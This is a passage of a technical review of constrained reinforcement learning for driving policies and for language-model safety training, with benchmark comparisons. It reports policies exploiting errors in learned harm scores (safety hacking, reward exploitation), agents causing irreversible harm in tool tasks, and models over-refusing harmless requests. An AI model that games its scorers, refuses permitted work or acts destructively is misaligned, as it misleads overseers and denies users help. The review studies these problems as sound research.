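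The policy maximises $Q_R-\lambda f$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average $f$ exceeds 0.5. This limit is loose, because a predicted 55% chance of a violation would satisfy it if there were no uncertainty. Much of the incentive to act safely probably comes from other parts of the method, since each violation also reduces the reward and the critic learns a large fixed penalty for unsafe actions.

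Hu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. On a long simulated route with intersections, a roundabout and a highway, their policy collided in 5% of test episodes, compared with 17% for a standard multiplier method and 12% for the best competing method. Removing the multi-level prediction raised the collision rate late in training from 6% to about 11%. At two successive intersections with traffic lights and heavy traffic, the policy made better progress than a simple rule-based driver but collided just as often, in 3% of episodes.

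The policy also succeeded more often than ten licensed drivers in two emergency scenarios. The drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors, so this result is only weak evidence of how the policy and the drivers would compare on a real road.

### Sharing responsibility among cars

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains several automated cars to merge from a ramp into traffic that includes human drivers. Each car's cost combines collisions with the inverse time-to-collision ($1/\mathrm{TTC}$) for the nearest vehicles in front and behind. A car therefore incurs cost when another vehicle approaches too fast from behind, even if it did not create the danger and could do nothing about it.

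To find out which car could have reduced the danger, CARGO compares each action with safer alternatives.

1. For every action a car could take, a generative model produces several possible futures for that car and the others.
2. A cost predictor scores each future. The average of the worst scores is the tail risk of the action, $R(a)$.
3. The method builds a safer reference policy by multiplying the current probability of each action by $e^{-\beta R(a)}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
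4. The car's responsibility is the risk of its actual action minus the average risk under the reference policy, or zero if the difference is negative.

Suppose a merging car accelerates 80% of the time, with a risk of 0.6, and brakes 20% of the time, with a risk of 0.1. With $\beta=5$, the reference policy accelerates 25% of the time and has an average risk of 0.22. If the car accelerates, its responsibility is 0.38. If every available action had a risk of 0.6, its responsibility would be zero.

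Because the reference policy depends on the car's habits, a habitually reckless car oddly bears less responsibility for the same action. If the same car accelerates 99% of the time, the reference policy still accelerates 89% of the time, and the car's responsibility for accelerating falls to 0.05. A larger $\beta$ reduces this effect.

Responsibility then determines how much each car's policy has to improve. Training first looks for a policy with more reward inside a trust region. If its predicted costs stay within the limits, with a safety margin, training accepts it. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest policy that meets the cost limits and reduces each car's risk by at least

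$$\min\!\Big(m\,\frac{\chi}{\chi+\sigma},\ \kappa\sqrt{2\delta\,g^\top H^{-1}g}\Big),$$

where $\chi$ is the car's responsibility, $g$ is the gradient that reduces its risk, and $m$, $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The square root is the largest reduction possible within the trust region, according to a straight-line approximation. A car with more responsibility has to change more, but never by more than one update can achieve. If the cars can't all meet their requirements at once, the method scales the requirements down.

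Teng and colleagues report that, in dense simulated traffic, their method's success rate was 66% higher and its crash rate 56% lower, in relative terms, than those of the best rival on each measure. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the rival with the highest success rate must have succeeded in at most about 60% of episodes.

CARGO and RSS use "responsibility" in different senses. An investigator can check after a crash whether a car kept the distance that RSS requires. CARGO's responsibility figure depends on a learned prediction of what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder to check.

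### Charging only for unsafe events

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* compares two detailed danger scores, time-to-collision (TTC) and a risk field around the car, with a flat cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. Using either score as the cost sped up early learning but produced a worse final policy than the flat cost. The paper suggests that a danger score covers only certain kinds of risk and so discourages the policy from finding other safe solutions. It gives no figures for these trials.

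Another setup penalised leaving the road less than colliding. The car then learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles.

COX-Q trains the policy with a multiplier and a squared penalty on an upper estimate of future cost. Its exploration takes gradient conflict into account only when the cost is above the limit. It was tested in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, on overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection without traffic lights and turning at a T-junction. The policy set the car's acceleration and steering every quarter of a second. Training lasted 512,000 steps and was followed by 2,000 test episodes per scenario. CAL is another multiplier method with a squared penalty, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration.

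| Result | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions or off-road | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Overtaking: ran out of time | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection: collisions or off-road | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| T-junction: collisions or off-road | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| Unsafe events in training, all scenarios | 3,958 | 10,641 | 4,582 |

COX-Q was about as safe as ORAC when overtaking, but ORAC failed to finish in 44% of those episodes. CAL had fewer unsafe events during training. Each method had only one training run, so differences as small as 14 against 19 may be due to luck.

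None of the methods came close to meeting the limit, an average cost of 0.01 per episode. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the limit allows one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 7 per 1,000 at the intersection, about 10 at the T-junction and about 51 when overtaking. The researchers chose such a low limit to keep the constraint active throughout training. Even the lowest of these rates is far too high for a real car, since a commuter who crossed ten such intersections a day would have an accident about every two weeks.

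### What the simulators leave out

Simulated crash rates don't translate directly into real ones. Researchers deliberately design difficult scenarios that real drivers meet less often, and the simulators leave out many causes of real crashes.

- **Perception errors.** The policy in BAP-SRL receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users from the simulator. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores sensor noise and blocked views. A TTC calculated from a wrong speed may be badly wrong, and a cyclist hidden behind a van has no TTC at all.
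- **Realistic behaviour.** The cyclist in BAP-SRL has only three patterns of behaviour, so a policy may learn those patterns instead of learning to deal with cyclists. In SMARTS, other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling. The COX-Q paper blames this for the high number of collisions when overtaking.
- **Vehicle physics and faults.** By default, a car in SMARTS can stop from its highest speed in 0.1 seconds. The COX-Q researchers replaced this with a maximum braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared. Neither their tests nor those of Lian and colleagues include worn brakes, icy roads or failed sensors.
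- **Rare events.** Li and colleagues show one case in which three crashed cars block an intersection. RUDC's uncertainty rose, and the car slowed down and crept around them. That is encouraging, but a single case can't show how often the method would succeed.

More test runs don't solve these problems. If a policy completed 2,000 runs without a crash, its crash rate in that simulator would probably be below 0.15%, but the runs wouldn't measure the risk from events that the simulator can't produce.

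### Linking simulated risk to real crashes

A useful test would start with recordings of real drives, including crashes and near misses. Researchers would calculate the risk score from what the car's sensors detected at the time, before looking at the outcome. If the score is sound, crashes should follow high scores more often than low ones, and a score meant as a probability should match how often crashes occurred. Researchers could also reconstruct real crashes in the simulator and check whether the cars crash there too, at similar speeds.

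That would still not justify training on the score. A short TTC may predict crashes among human drivers because distracted drivers tend to have both. A policy trained to avoid short TTCs may have fewer of them without any change in what causes its crashes. Researchers would therefore also need to rank several *trained* policies by their simulated risk in advance and compare this ranking with their crash rates on the same real roads.

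Comparing the crash rates of two driving policies takes a great deal of driving. If one policy crashes once per million kilometres and another crashes 20% less often, each would have to drive about 350 million kilometres for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Minor collisions and hard braking are more frequent, so comparing their rates would take less driving, but researchers would first have to show that these events predict serious crashes for automated cars.

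## Limiting harm when training language models

When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. Reward measures how helpful the answer is, and cost measures how harmful it is. The two conflict most clearly when somebody asks how to commit a crime, because a full answer that helps the user is also harmful, and a refusal avoids the harm but gives no help.

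A simulator can detect a collision but not harm in a piece of text, so training relies on scores from two other networks that have learned from people's judgements. The networks usually give their scores only at the end of the answer. Training also penalises the policy for moving far from the starting model, partly to stop it from exploiting errors in the scores.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm throughout the process.

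1. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. It estimates the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(R(y_1)-R(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.
3. A cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, and also from the safety labels. It treats $\sigma(C(y))$ as the probability that $y$ is harmful, so a cost of 2 means 88%, a cost of −2 means 12%, and zero is the boundary.
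4. The language model trains to maximise average reward while a Lagrangian multiplier enforces a limit on average cost.

Dai and colleagues went through this process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model without any earlier RLHF. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. According to crowdworkers' labels, harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also rose, and the human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because every round also added new prompts and labels.

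### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first required $C\le 0$ for every answer, but replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". If a policy gives two answers equally often, with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets the limit although half its answers are harmful.

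This can happen because the cost model gives negative scores to safe answers. If costs could never fall below zero, an average limit of zero would rule out every harmful answer. Peng and colleagues therefore replace $C$ with $\max(0,C)$ and train on

$$R(y)-\lambda\max(0,\,C(y)).$$

A safe answer now earns no credit for being even safer, so training rewards it only for being more helpful. The penalty $\lambda$ grows up to a cap as long as any sampled answer is harmful, and it never falls. If the policy never becomes perfectly safe, $\lambda$ can reach the cap, which leaves a fixed penalty that an engineer chose.

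Peng and colleagues compared their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. Changes in helpfulness are relative to the model before safety training.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
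| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The third row supports the complaint about averages, because that policy is well inside the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers are harmful. More surprisingly, the stricter limit did not reduce helpfulness. One plausible reason is that RePO stops making safe answers safer and can use those updates to make them more helpful. But these helpfulness scores don't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

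Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, measured the effect of safety training on ordinary requests. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. For every unsafe training prompt, the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold, and for every harmless prompt it must be below another. Each prompt has its own multiplier, so a difficult prompt can have a large multiplier without affecting the easy ones.

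With these limits, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With average limits, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. A stricter average limit may not be a good substitute, because it left the largest violations in place on a separate task, ranking search results.

Some individual limits may be too strict to meet, so Hounie and colleagues also tested a version that can loosen the limit for any prompt but incurs a penalty for doing so. The model trained this way stayed closer to the original helpful model, but the share of its answers that a cost model judged harmless fell from 96% to 77%, or to 60% when the penalty was smaller.

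Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs instead. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of answers does not exceed. Their method, RAD, compares the policy $\pi$ with the starting model at every $q$ and requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters most. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. With all the weight on the costliest answers, as in CVaR, 97% of answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but helpfulness was lower and average cost was higher. Three other weightings reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

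Equal weights don't prevent compensation, because the formula leaves out any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers cost −5 and half cost 5. A policy with half its answers costing −25 and half costing 10 satisfies the requirement for $\kappa=10$, since half of the distribution improved by 20. But its harmful answers have become worse, and its average cost of −7.5 would fail even an ordinary limit of −10. The requirement would reject this policy if the weight were on the costly half.

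### Rare harm from agents

Averages can also hide rare harm when every request is harmless. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that use software tools, for example to change or delete files. In its benchmark, SafeTask, about one episode in eight contains a hidden hazard that makes doing the task directly likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check first, but checking always slightly reduces the reward.

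A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, $z_i$, serves as the advantage of run $i$. TAP instead uses

$$A_i=1-G\,w_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}},$$

where $G$ is the number of runs. The worst runs therefore dominate the update. The table shows an invented group of ten runs.

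| Behaviour | Runs | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once and succeeds | 6 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Checks first | 3 | 0.8 | −0.06 | 0.97 |
| Acts at once and does harm | 1 | −0.2 | −2.90 | −8.84 |

Acting at once earns an average reward of 0.83, slightly more than checking. GRPO makes acting at once more common because the advantages for that action add up to 0.17. Under TAP they add up to −2.90, so the agent learns to check.

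Dong and colleagues tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised the share of hazardous SafeTask episodes that ended in harm from 91.6% to 99.7%. The share was 99.1% under GRPO with a multiplier on harm and 66.5% under TAP. The TAP-trained model still completed 99.0% of the tasks that contained no hazard. On a second benchmark, TAP reduced the same model's harm rate from 31.2% to zero. TAP helped OLMo-3-7B much less, reducing its harm rate on SafeTask only from 84.8% to 81.6%.

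It isn't clear why the multiplier failed, since the penalty on harm should keep rising until harm falls. The limit may have been too loose or the training too short. TAP also has a drawback, because it uses a fixed aversion to bad outcomes instead of a limit, so an engineer can't specify an acceptable rate of harm.

### How reliable a learned harm score is

People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed about safety only 67% of the time, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of answers correctly. Classification errors matter more as harm becomes rarer. If a cost model misjudges 14% of safe answers and 14% of harmful ones, a policy whose answers are harmful 2.45% of the time will appear to be harmful about 16% of the time.

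Han (2026) worked out in *Safety as a Budget* that if a score overstates the true rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles holds the true rate at the limit minus $b$. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. The scoring model reported a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%, so the limit on refusals was effectively −6%, which no policy can meet. The multiplier for that limit kept rising and pushed the model to answer more requests, which worked against the limit on harm.

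Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers. Across three runs, models trained with the corrected limits gave harmful answers to 4.8% of 1,037 adversarial prompts, compared with 7.6% for uncorrected limits and 8.9% for GRPO without limits. In a separate test, scores that understated harm switched the limit off, and harm stayed at about 12%.

GRPO can also cancel the multiplier $\lambda$. On a harmful prompt with harm score $p$, Han's reward before any correction is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ has no effect. Han avoided this by omitting the division or by standardising reward and cost separately.

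Correcting the average score doesn't remove every individual error, and training tends to steer the model toward the errors that remain. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines a related problem in systems that generate several answers and choose among those that a learned safety filter accepts. Suppose that 1% of generated answers are harmful but pass the filter, and that these answers have the highest reward. A system that generates one answer returns one of these 1% of the time, but a system that generates 100 returns one 63% of the time, because it chooses the accepted answer with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning creates similar pressure over many updates. Peng and colleagues had to scale their training signals carefully to keep the model from writing meaningless text that scored well.

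Evaluating a policy's safety therefore requires a judge that played no part in its training. RePO's 96.1% safety rate comes from the cost model it trained against, whereas GPT-4 rated 72.0% of its answers safe. The two evaluations used largely different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. RePO still did better than Safe RLHF, for which GPT-4 rated 51.2% of answers safe. RAD's advantage nearly disappeared under an independent judge. On adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred answers from RAD's CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and answers from Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and rated the rest as ties.

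*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. This protects against a model passing only because the sampled answers happened to be less harmful than usual, but not against errors in the cost model's harm scores.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can meet any limit on harm by refusing everything. Han found that instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, almost as low as training with corrected limits did. But the model then refused 25% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 4% after training. Han's separate limit on refusals and the refusal thresholds of Hounie and colleagues guard against such unnecessary refusals.

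The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the prompts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 mostly ordinary prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts about biological research, some harmless and some open to misuse. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the levels of risk but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

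Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation ($-0.03$) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. There may still be a trade-off within each model, which differences in how well models recognise harmful requests can hide.

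### Separate costs or one combined reward

Two comparisons by Dai and colleagues support modelling costs separately from reward. In the first, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. Their agreement fell to 61.7%, and the model trained on those preferences improved much less in harmlessness. In the second, Dai and colleagues kept separate reward and cost models but combined their scores with a fixed weight on cost. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable multiplier. However, they tested nothing between 2, a moderate weight, and 5, which sacrificed too much helpfulness, so a better fixed weight may lie between the two.

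Han's results suggest that a well-chosen fixed weight can match an adjustable multiplier. With one scoring model, a fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers and an adjustable multiplier gave 7.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. But Han chose that weight based on the highest value the multiplier reached in the constrained run. The multiplier's final value, 1.42, gave 12.0% harmful answers when used as a fixed weight. With another scoring model, a weight of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for corrected limits. The evidence is therefore stronger for separate labels than for an adjustable multiplier, which may mainly help by finding a good weight in fewer trial runs.

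A fair test would start with one model and one set of answers, and spend as much time labelling overall preferences as separate ones. Researchers would then train on a combined reward, on separate scores with many closely spaced fixed weights, and on separate scores with a multiplier, using the same amount of computing for each approach, including failed trials. They would run new attacks on each finished model, and people who didn't know which model wrote which answer would judge the results. The models compared would have to be equally helpful and refuse harmless requests equally rarely. Researchers would need about 3,800 judged answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 2% and 3% at the 5% significance level.

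## How well the methods keep their limits in tests

Most of the results come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with other methods. Shared benchmarks make it easier to compare results across papers because they fix the robots, the tasks and what counts as unsafe. But researchers still choose the limit and the measure of success, and the ranking of the methods often depends on those choices.

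### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which researchers still use in an extended version called Safety-Gymnasium. Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point has one control for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it has to coordinate to steer. Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target.

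Depending on the task, the robot has to keep out of marked areas and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random before every episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route. Three robots, three tasks and two hazard densities make 18 environments with constraints.

Every step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, whatever the robot touches. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. A robot could therefore break a vase in every episode and still meet the limit.

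The table gives three scores for each method: its final reward, its final excess over the cost limit and its average cost per step throughout training. Each score is divided by that of PPO, an ordinary method without a limit. If the limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 125, for example, PPO's excess is 100. A method with a cost of 50 has an excess of 25, so its violation score is 0.25. The scores are averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. TRPO is the trust-region method that CPO extends, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable multiplier to it.

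| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor performance in Safety Gym surprising. In the 2017 experiments, CPO had kept close to its limits while a multiplier method strayed during training. In Safety Gym, the multiplier methods did better even on cost during training, which CPO was designed to control. They attributed this to approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that Safety Gym's environments were harder than those used in 2017.

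That explanation is incomplete, because the multiplier methods also rely on approximations. A likely reason for the difference, which Ray and colleagues didn't test, is that a multiplier accumulates past errors. Suppose CPO always predicts too low a cost, so that every update leaves the actual cost 10 above the limit. CPO calculates a new penalty weight at each update, so the same error can recur indefinitely. A multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, which eventually corrects a persistent error.

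Ray and colleagues ran CPO without the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues had used in 2017. Shaping made only a small difference in the earlier experiments, so its absence probably doesn't explain most of the violations. The settings may explain more, because Ray and colleagues tuned each type of method by hand and warned that the results might not reflect the best performance of any method.

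The multiplier methods kept their limits partly because their agents did very little of the task. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian had a reward score of 0.054 and PPO-Lagrangian had a score of zero, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk well. CPO had a reward score of 0.552 with Doggo, but its violation score of 1.065 was worse than that of unconstrained PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian was more useful with Point, where it scored 0.565 for reward and only 0.014 for violations. Nobody knows the highest reward possible within the limit in these environments, so it is hard to say how much of the lost reward was unavoidable.

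### Violation rates in a 2026 comparison

Hao and colleagues compared CCPO with seven other constrained methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. FOCOPS and CUP are simpler methods related to CPO, P3O adds a penalty for excess cost, and FRI learns which states are feasible. Each table cell gives the violation rate as a percentage and the reward as a plain number, both averaged over five runs and the last tenth of training.

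| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.91%, 23.7 | 0.48%, 28.6 | 0.30%, 25.1 | 4.49%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.17%, 22.4 | 46.89%, 12.7 | 4.79%, 25.7 | 26.12%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50%, 19.3 | 48.47%, 25.8 | 3.29%, 21.9 | 17.63%, 3.3 |
| FOCOPS | 61.82%, 9.2 | 62.44%, 13.1 | 7.83%, 9.9 | 8.06%, 1.9 |
| CUP | 41.11%, 21.0 | 16.50%, −1.4 | 2.10%, 17.5 | 15.23%, 4.0 |
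| P3O | 17.44%, 6.8 | 12.62%, 7.8 | 1.76%, 18.2 | 7.34%, 0.6 |
| PCRPO | 42.79%, 22.0 | 11.88%, 24.9 | 16.82%, 8.8 | 6.62%, 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.78%, 18.1 | 6.56%, 30.7 | 8.29%, 10.1 | 83.55%, 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and almost tied with FRI on PointGoal. It gave up little reward on most tasks, but earned less than CPO, PCRPO and FRI on RacecarGoal.

The table doesn't show whether the other methods kept their limits, because Hao and colleagues don't state what those cost limits were or exactly what counts as a violation. If any unsafe step counts and the limit was the usual 25, a policy could take unsafe steps in 47% of episodes, at a cost of 50 per episode, and still have an average cost of only 23.5. If an episode counts only when its own cost exceeds the limit, a policy whose average cost equals the limit might exceed it in about half of its episodes. The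 rates for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal and CarGoal, all between 46% and 51%, are compatible with either explanation.

Unlike CPO, CCPO has no cost limit and reduces risk as far as it can. The comparison is good evidence that CCPO's policies break the rules less often than CPO's, but it isn't evidence that CPO fails to limit average cost.

The DoggoGoal column also differs sharply from the 2019 results, since PPO-Lagrangian now earns most of the reward that CCPO does. Better code, longer training or an easier version of the task could explain this. Hao and colleagues don't state which hazard density they used.

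### The same methods with limits of 0 and 15

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other methods, each with a limit of zero. They then ran four of the ten again with the same code but a limit of 15.

The table shows three of those methods. The percentage is the share of episodes without a violation. The other number is the "safe reward", the average reward when counting episodes with a violation as zero. For Car Circle and Point Goal, the table uses the versions with the most hazards. Swimmer is a swimming robot with a speed limit.

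| Method and limit | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, 0 | 99%, 1.0 | 86%, −1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |
| CPO, 15 | 54%, 8.3 | 69%, 0.3 | 0.1%, 0.0 |
| C-TRPO, 0 | 97%, 0.5 | 88%, −2.2 | 97%, −18 |
| C-TRPO, 15 | 69%, 11 | 66%, 1.2 | 0.9%, 0.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, 0 | 81%, 11 | 79%, 0.1 | 33%, 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, 15 | 44%, 6.8 | 82%, −0.2 | 0%, 0.0 |
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 68%, 1.6 | 98%, 48 |

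On Swimmer, raising CPO's limit from 0 to 15 reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 99% to 0.1%. A policy allowed to swim too fast for 15 steps per episode can do so in nearly every episode, and its safe reward is then almost zero by definition, however well the robot swims. On Car Circle, the same change raised the violation rate from 1% to 46%, close to CPO's rate in Hao and colleagues' CarGoal test. A high violation rate can therefore result from the limit the researchers chose.

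How SB-TRPO compares with C-TRPO also depends on the limit. With a limit of zero, C-TRPO has a negative reward on Point Goal and SB-TRPO is clearly more useful. With a limit of 15, C-TRPO has only slightly less reward and slightly more violations than SB-TRPO on that task. On Car Circle, C-TRPO gets more reward than SB-TRPO, but it has violations in 31% of episodes, compared with 1% for SB-TRPO. SB-TRPO is the better choice there if every violation is serious.

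In the tests with a limit of zero, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS all avoided violations in nearly every episode on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. FOCOPS had the highest average reward of the three, at 970 compared with 860 for SB-TRPO, but rewards varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much.

In their own test, Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine methods, using limits above zero. C-TRPO ended training within the limits, while CPO and CUP ended above them. TRPO-Lagrangian also ended within the limits, but it exceeded them more during training than the other methods that ended within them. P3O had the least excess cost during training because it stayed far below the limits, which also reduced its reward.

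### Planning problems with a known best answer

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on industrial planning problems instead of robots. Its nine environments include running power stations, storing energy, managing stock, blending fuels and scheduling factory equipment. Many of these combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous quantities, so a small change in an action can make a plan impossible.

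For most of these problems, an ordinary optimisation program can find the best plan that obeys every constraint. Researchers can therefore measure how far a learned policy falls short of that plan, which they can't do in Safety Gym. Ramanujam and colleagues counted a problem as reasonably solved if a policy came within 35% of the best reward and had a cost below 25. At least one of the eight methods managed this on five of the eight problems in the main comparison, but none did on fuel blending or the two factory scheduling problems.

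TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall, meeting the cost limit of 25 on five problems. CPO met it on four, and methods that learn from stored experience met it on only one or two.

CPO looks much worse on the paper's other measure. Ramanujam and colleagues first discarded any method that another method beat on both reward and cost. They then scored the rest with

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

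where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are reward and cost, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on that problem. The best method was the one with the highest score over the widest range of weights $\alpha$. TRPO-Lagrangian won on three problems and CPO on none.

The rescaling can hide whether a method kept its limit. If three methods have costs of 20, 200 and 5,000, the first two differ by less than 0.04 after rescaling, although only the first is below the limit of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, rescaling sometimes favours methods with high rewards.

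The costs also don't always represent physical harm. In the factory problems, the simulator corrects impossible actions before carrying them out and assigns a cost based on the size of the correction. A policy can therefore have a high cost even if the factory never does anything unsafe.

### Why rankings differ between papers

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score results. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks its limit below every policy that keeps it, whatever their rewards. If the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 26 ranks below one with a cost of 24 that earns almost no reward. Ramanujam and colleagues' score would usually rank the first policy higher.

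Measures of safety during training differ too. Ray and colleagues count all cost, while Milosevic and colleagues count only the excess over the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and cost stays at 25 throughout one training run but alternates between 0 and 50 in another. Both runs have the same average cost, but the second exceeds the limit by an average of 12.5. A third run with a steady cost of 5 has no excess, like the first, but has only a fifth as many unsafe steps.

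Milosevic and colleagues also leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps a few unusual runs from dominating the comparison, but it is a strange way to measure safety because, with 40 runs per method, the size of the ten worst violations has no effect on the score.

The safe reward that Wagner and colleagues use counts an episode with a violation as zero, so that episode scores better than a safe one with a negative reward. On Point Goal, for example, CPO's average reward was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3.

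Tuning can matter as much as the choice of measure. Wagner and colleagues ran the rival methods with a software library's default settings, changing only the limit. With a limit of zero, a multiplier can rise but never fall, so its starting value and step size have lasting effects, and defaults that suit a limit of 25 may work poorly. For SB-TRPO, they tried several values of the safety bias, though this probably gave it only a modest advantage, since changing the bias mostly exchanged reward for safety. SB-TRPO also used 50 iterations of conjugate gradients per update, compared with 15 for CPO, and worked without a critic in the main test. These differences make it harder to attribute the results to its update rule alone.

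Researchers who invent a method know best how to tune it and have less reason to tune its rivals well. The PID controller did well for Stooke and colleagues, who chose its gains by hand, but it had a negative reward on all four of Wagner and colleagues' goal and pushing tasks. Such bias is less of a concern with the Safety Gym results, which went against a method that one of the researchers had helped to invent, or with those of Ramanujam and colleagues, who had no new method to promote. TRPO-Lagrangian's record is also unusually consistent, since three separate groups found it comparatively good at staying within limits set above zero.

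Most of these comparisons used three or five training runs per method. That is enough to show that CCPO had fewer violations than CPO on CarGoal, where the gap was 46 percentage points and the standard deviations were 0.14 and 2.88. On RacecarGoal, more runs would be needed to tell whether CCPO has fewer violations than P3O. CCPO's violation rate was 4.5% and P3O's was 7.3%, but P3O's had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so the gap is smaller than its standard error.

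### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same version of each task, the same definition of a violation, the same network and the same number of training steps for every method. Each method would also get the same amount of computing for tuning, counting its inventors' trial runs during development. Ideally, people who hadn't invented any of the methods would run the test.

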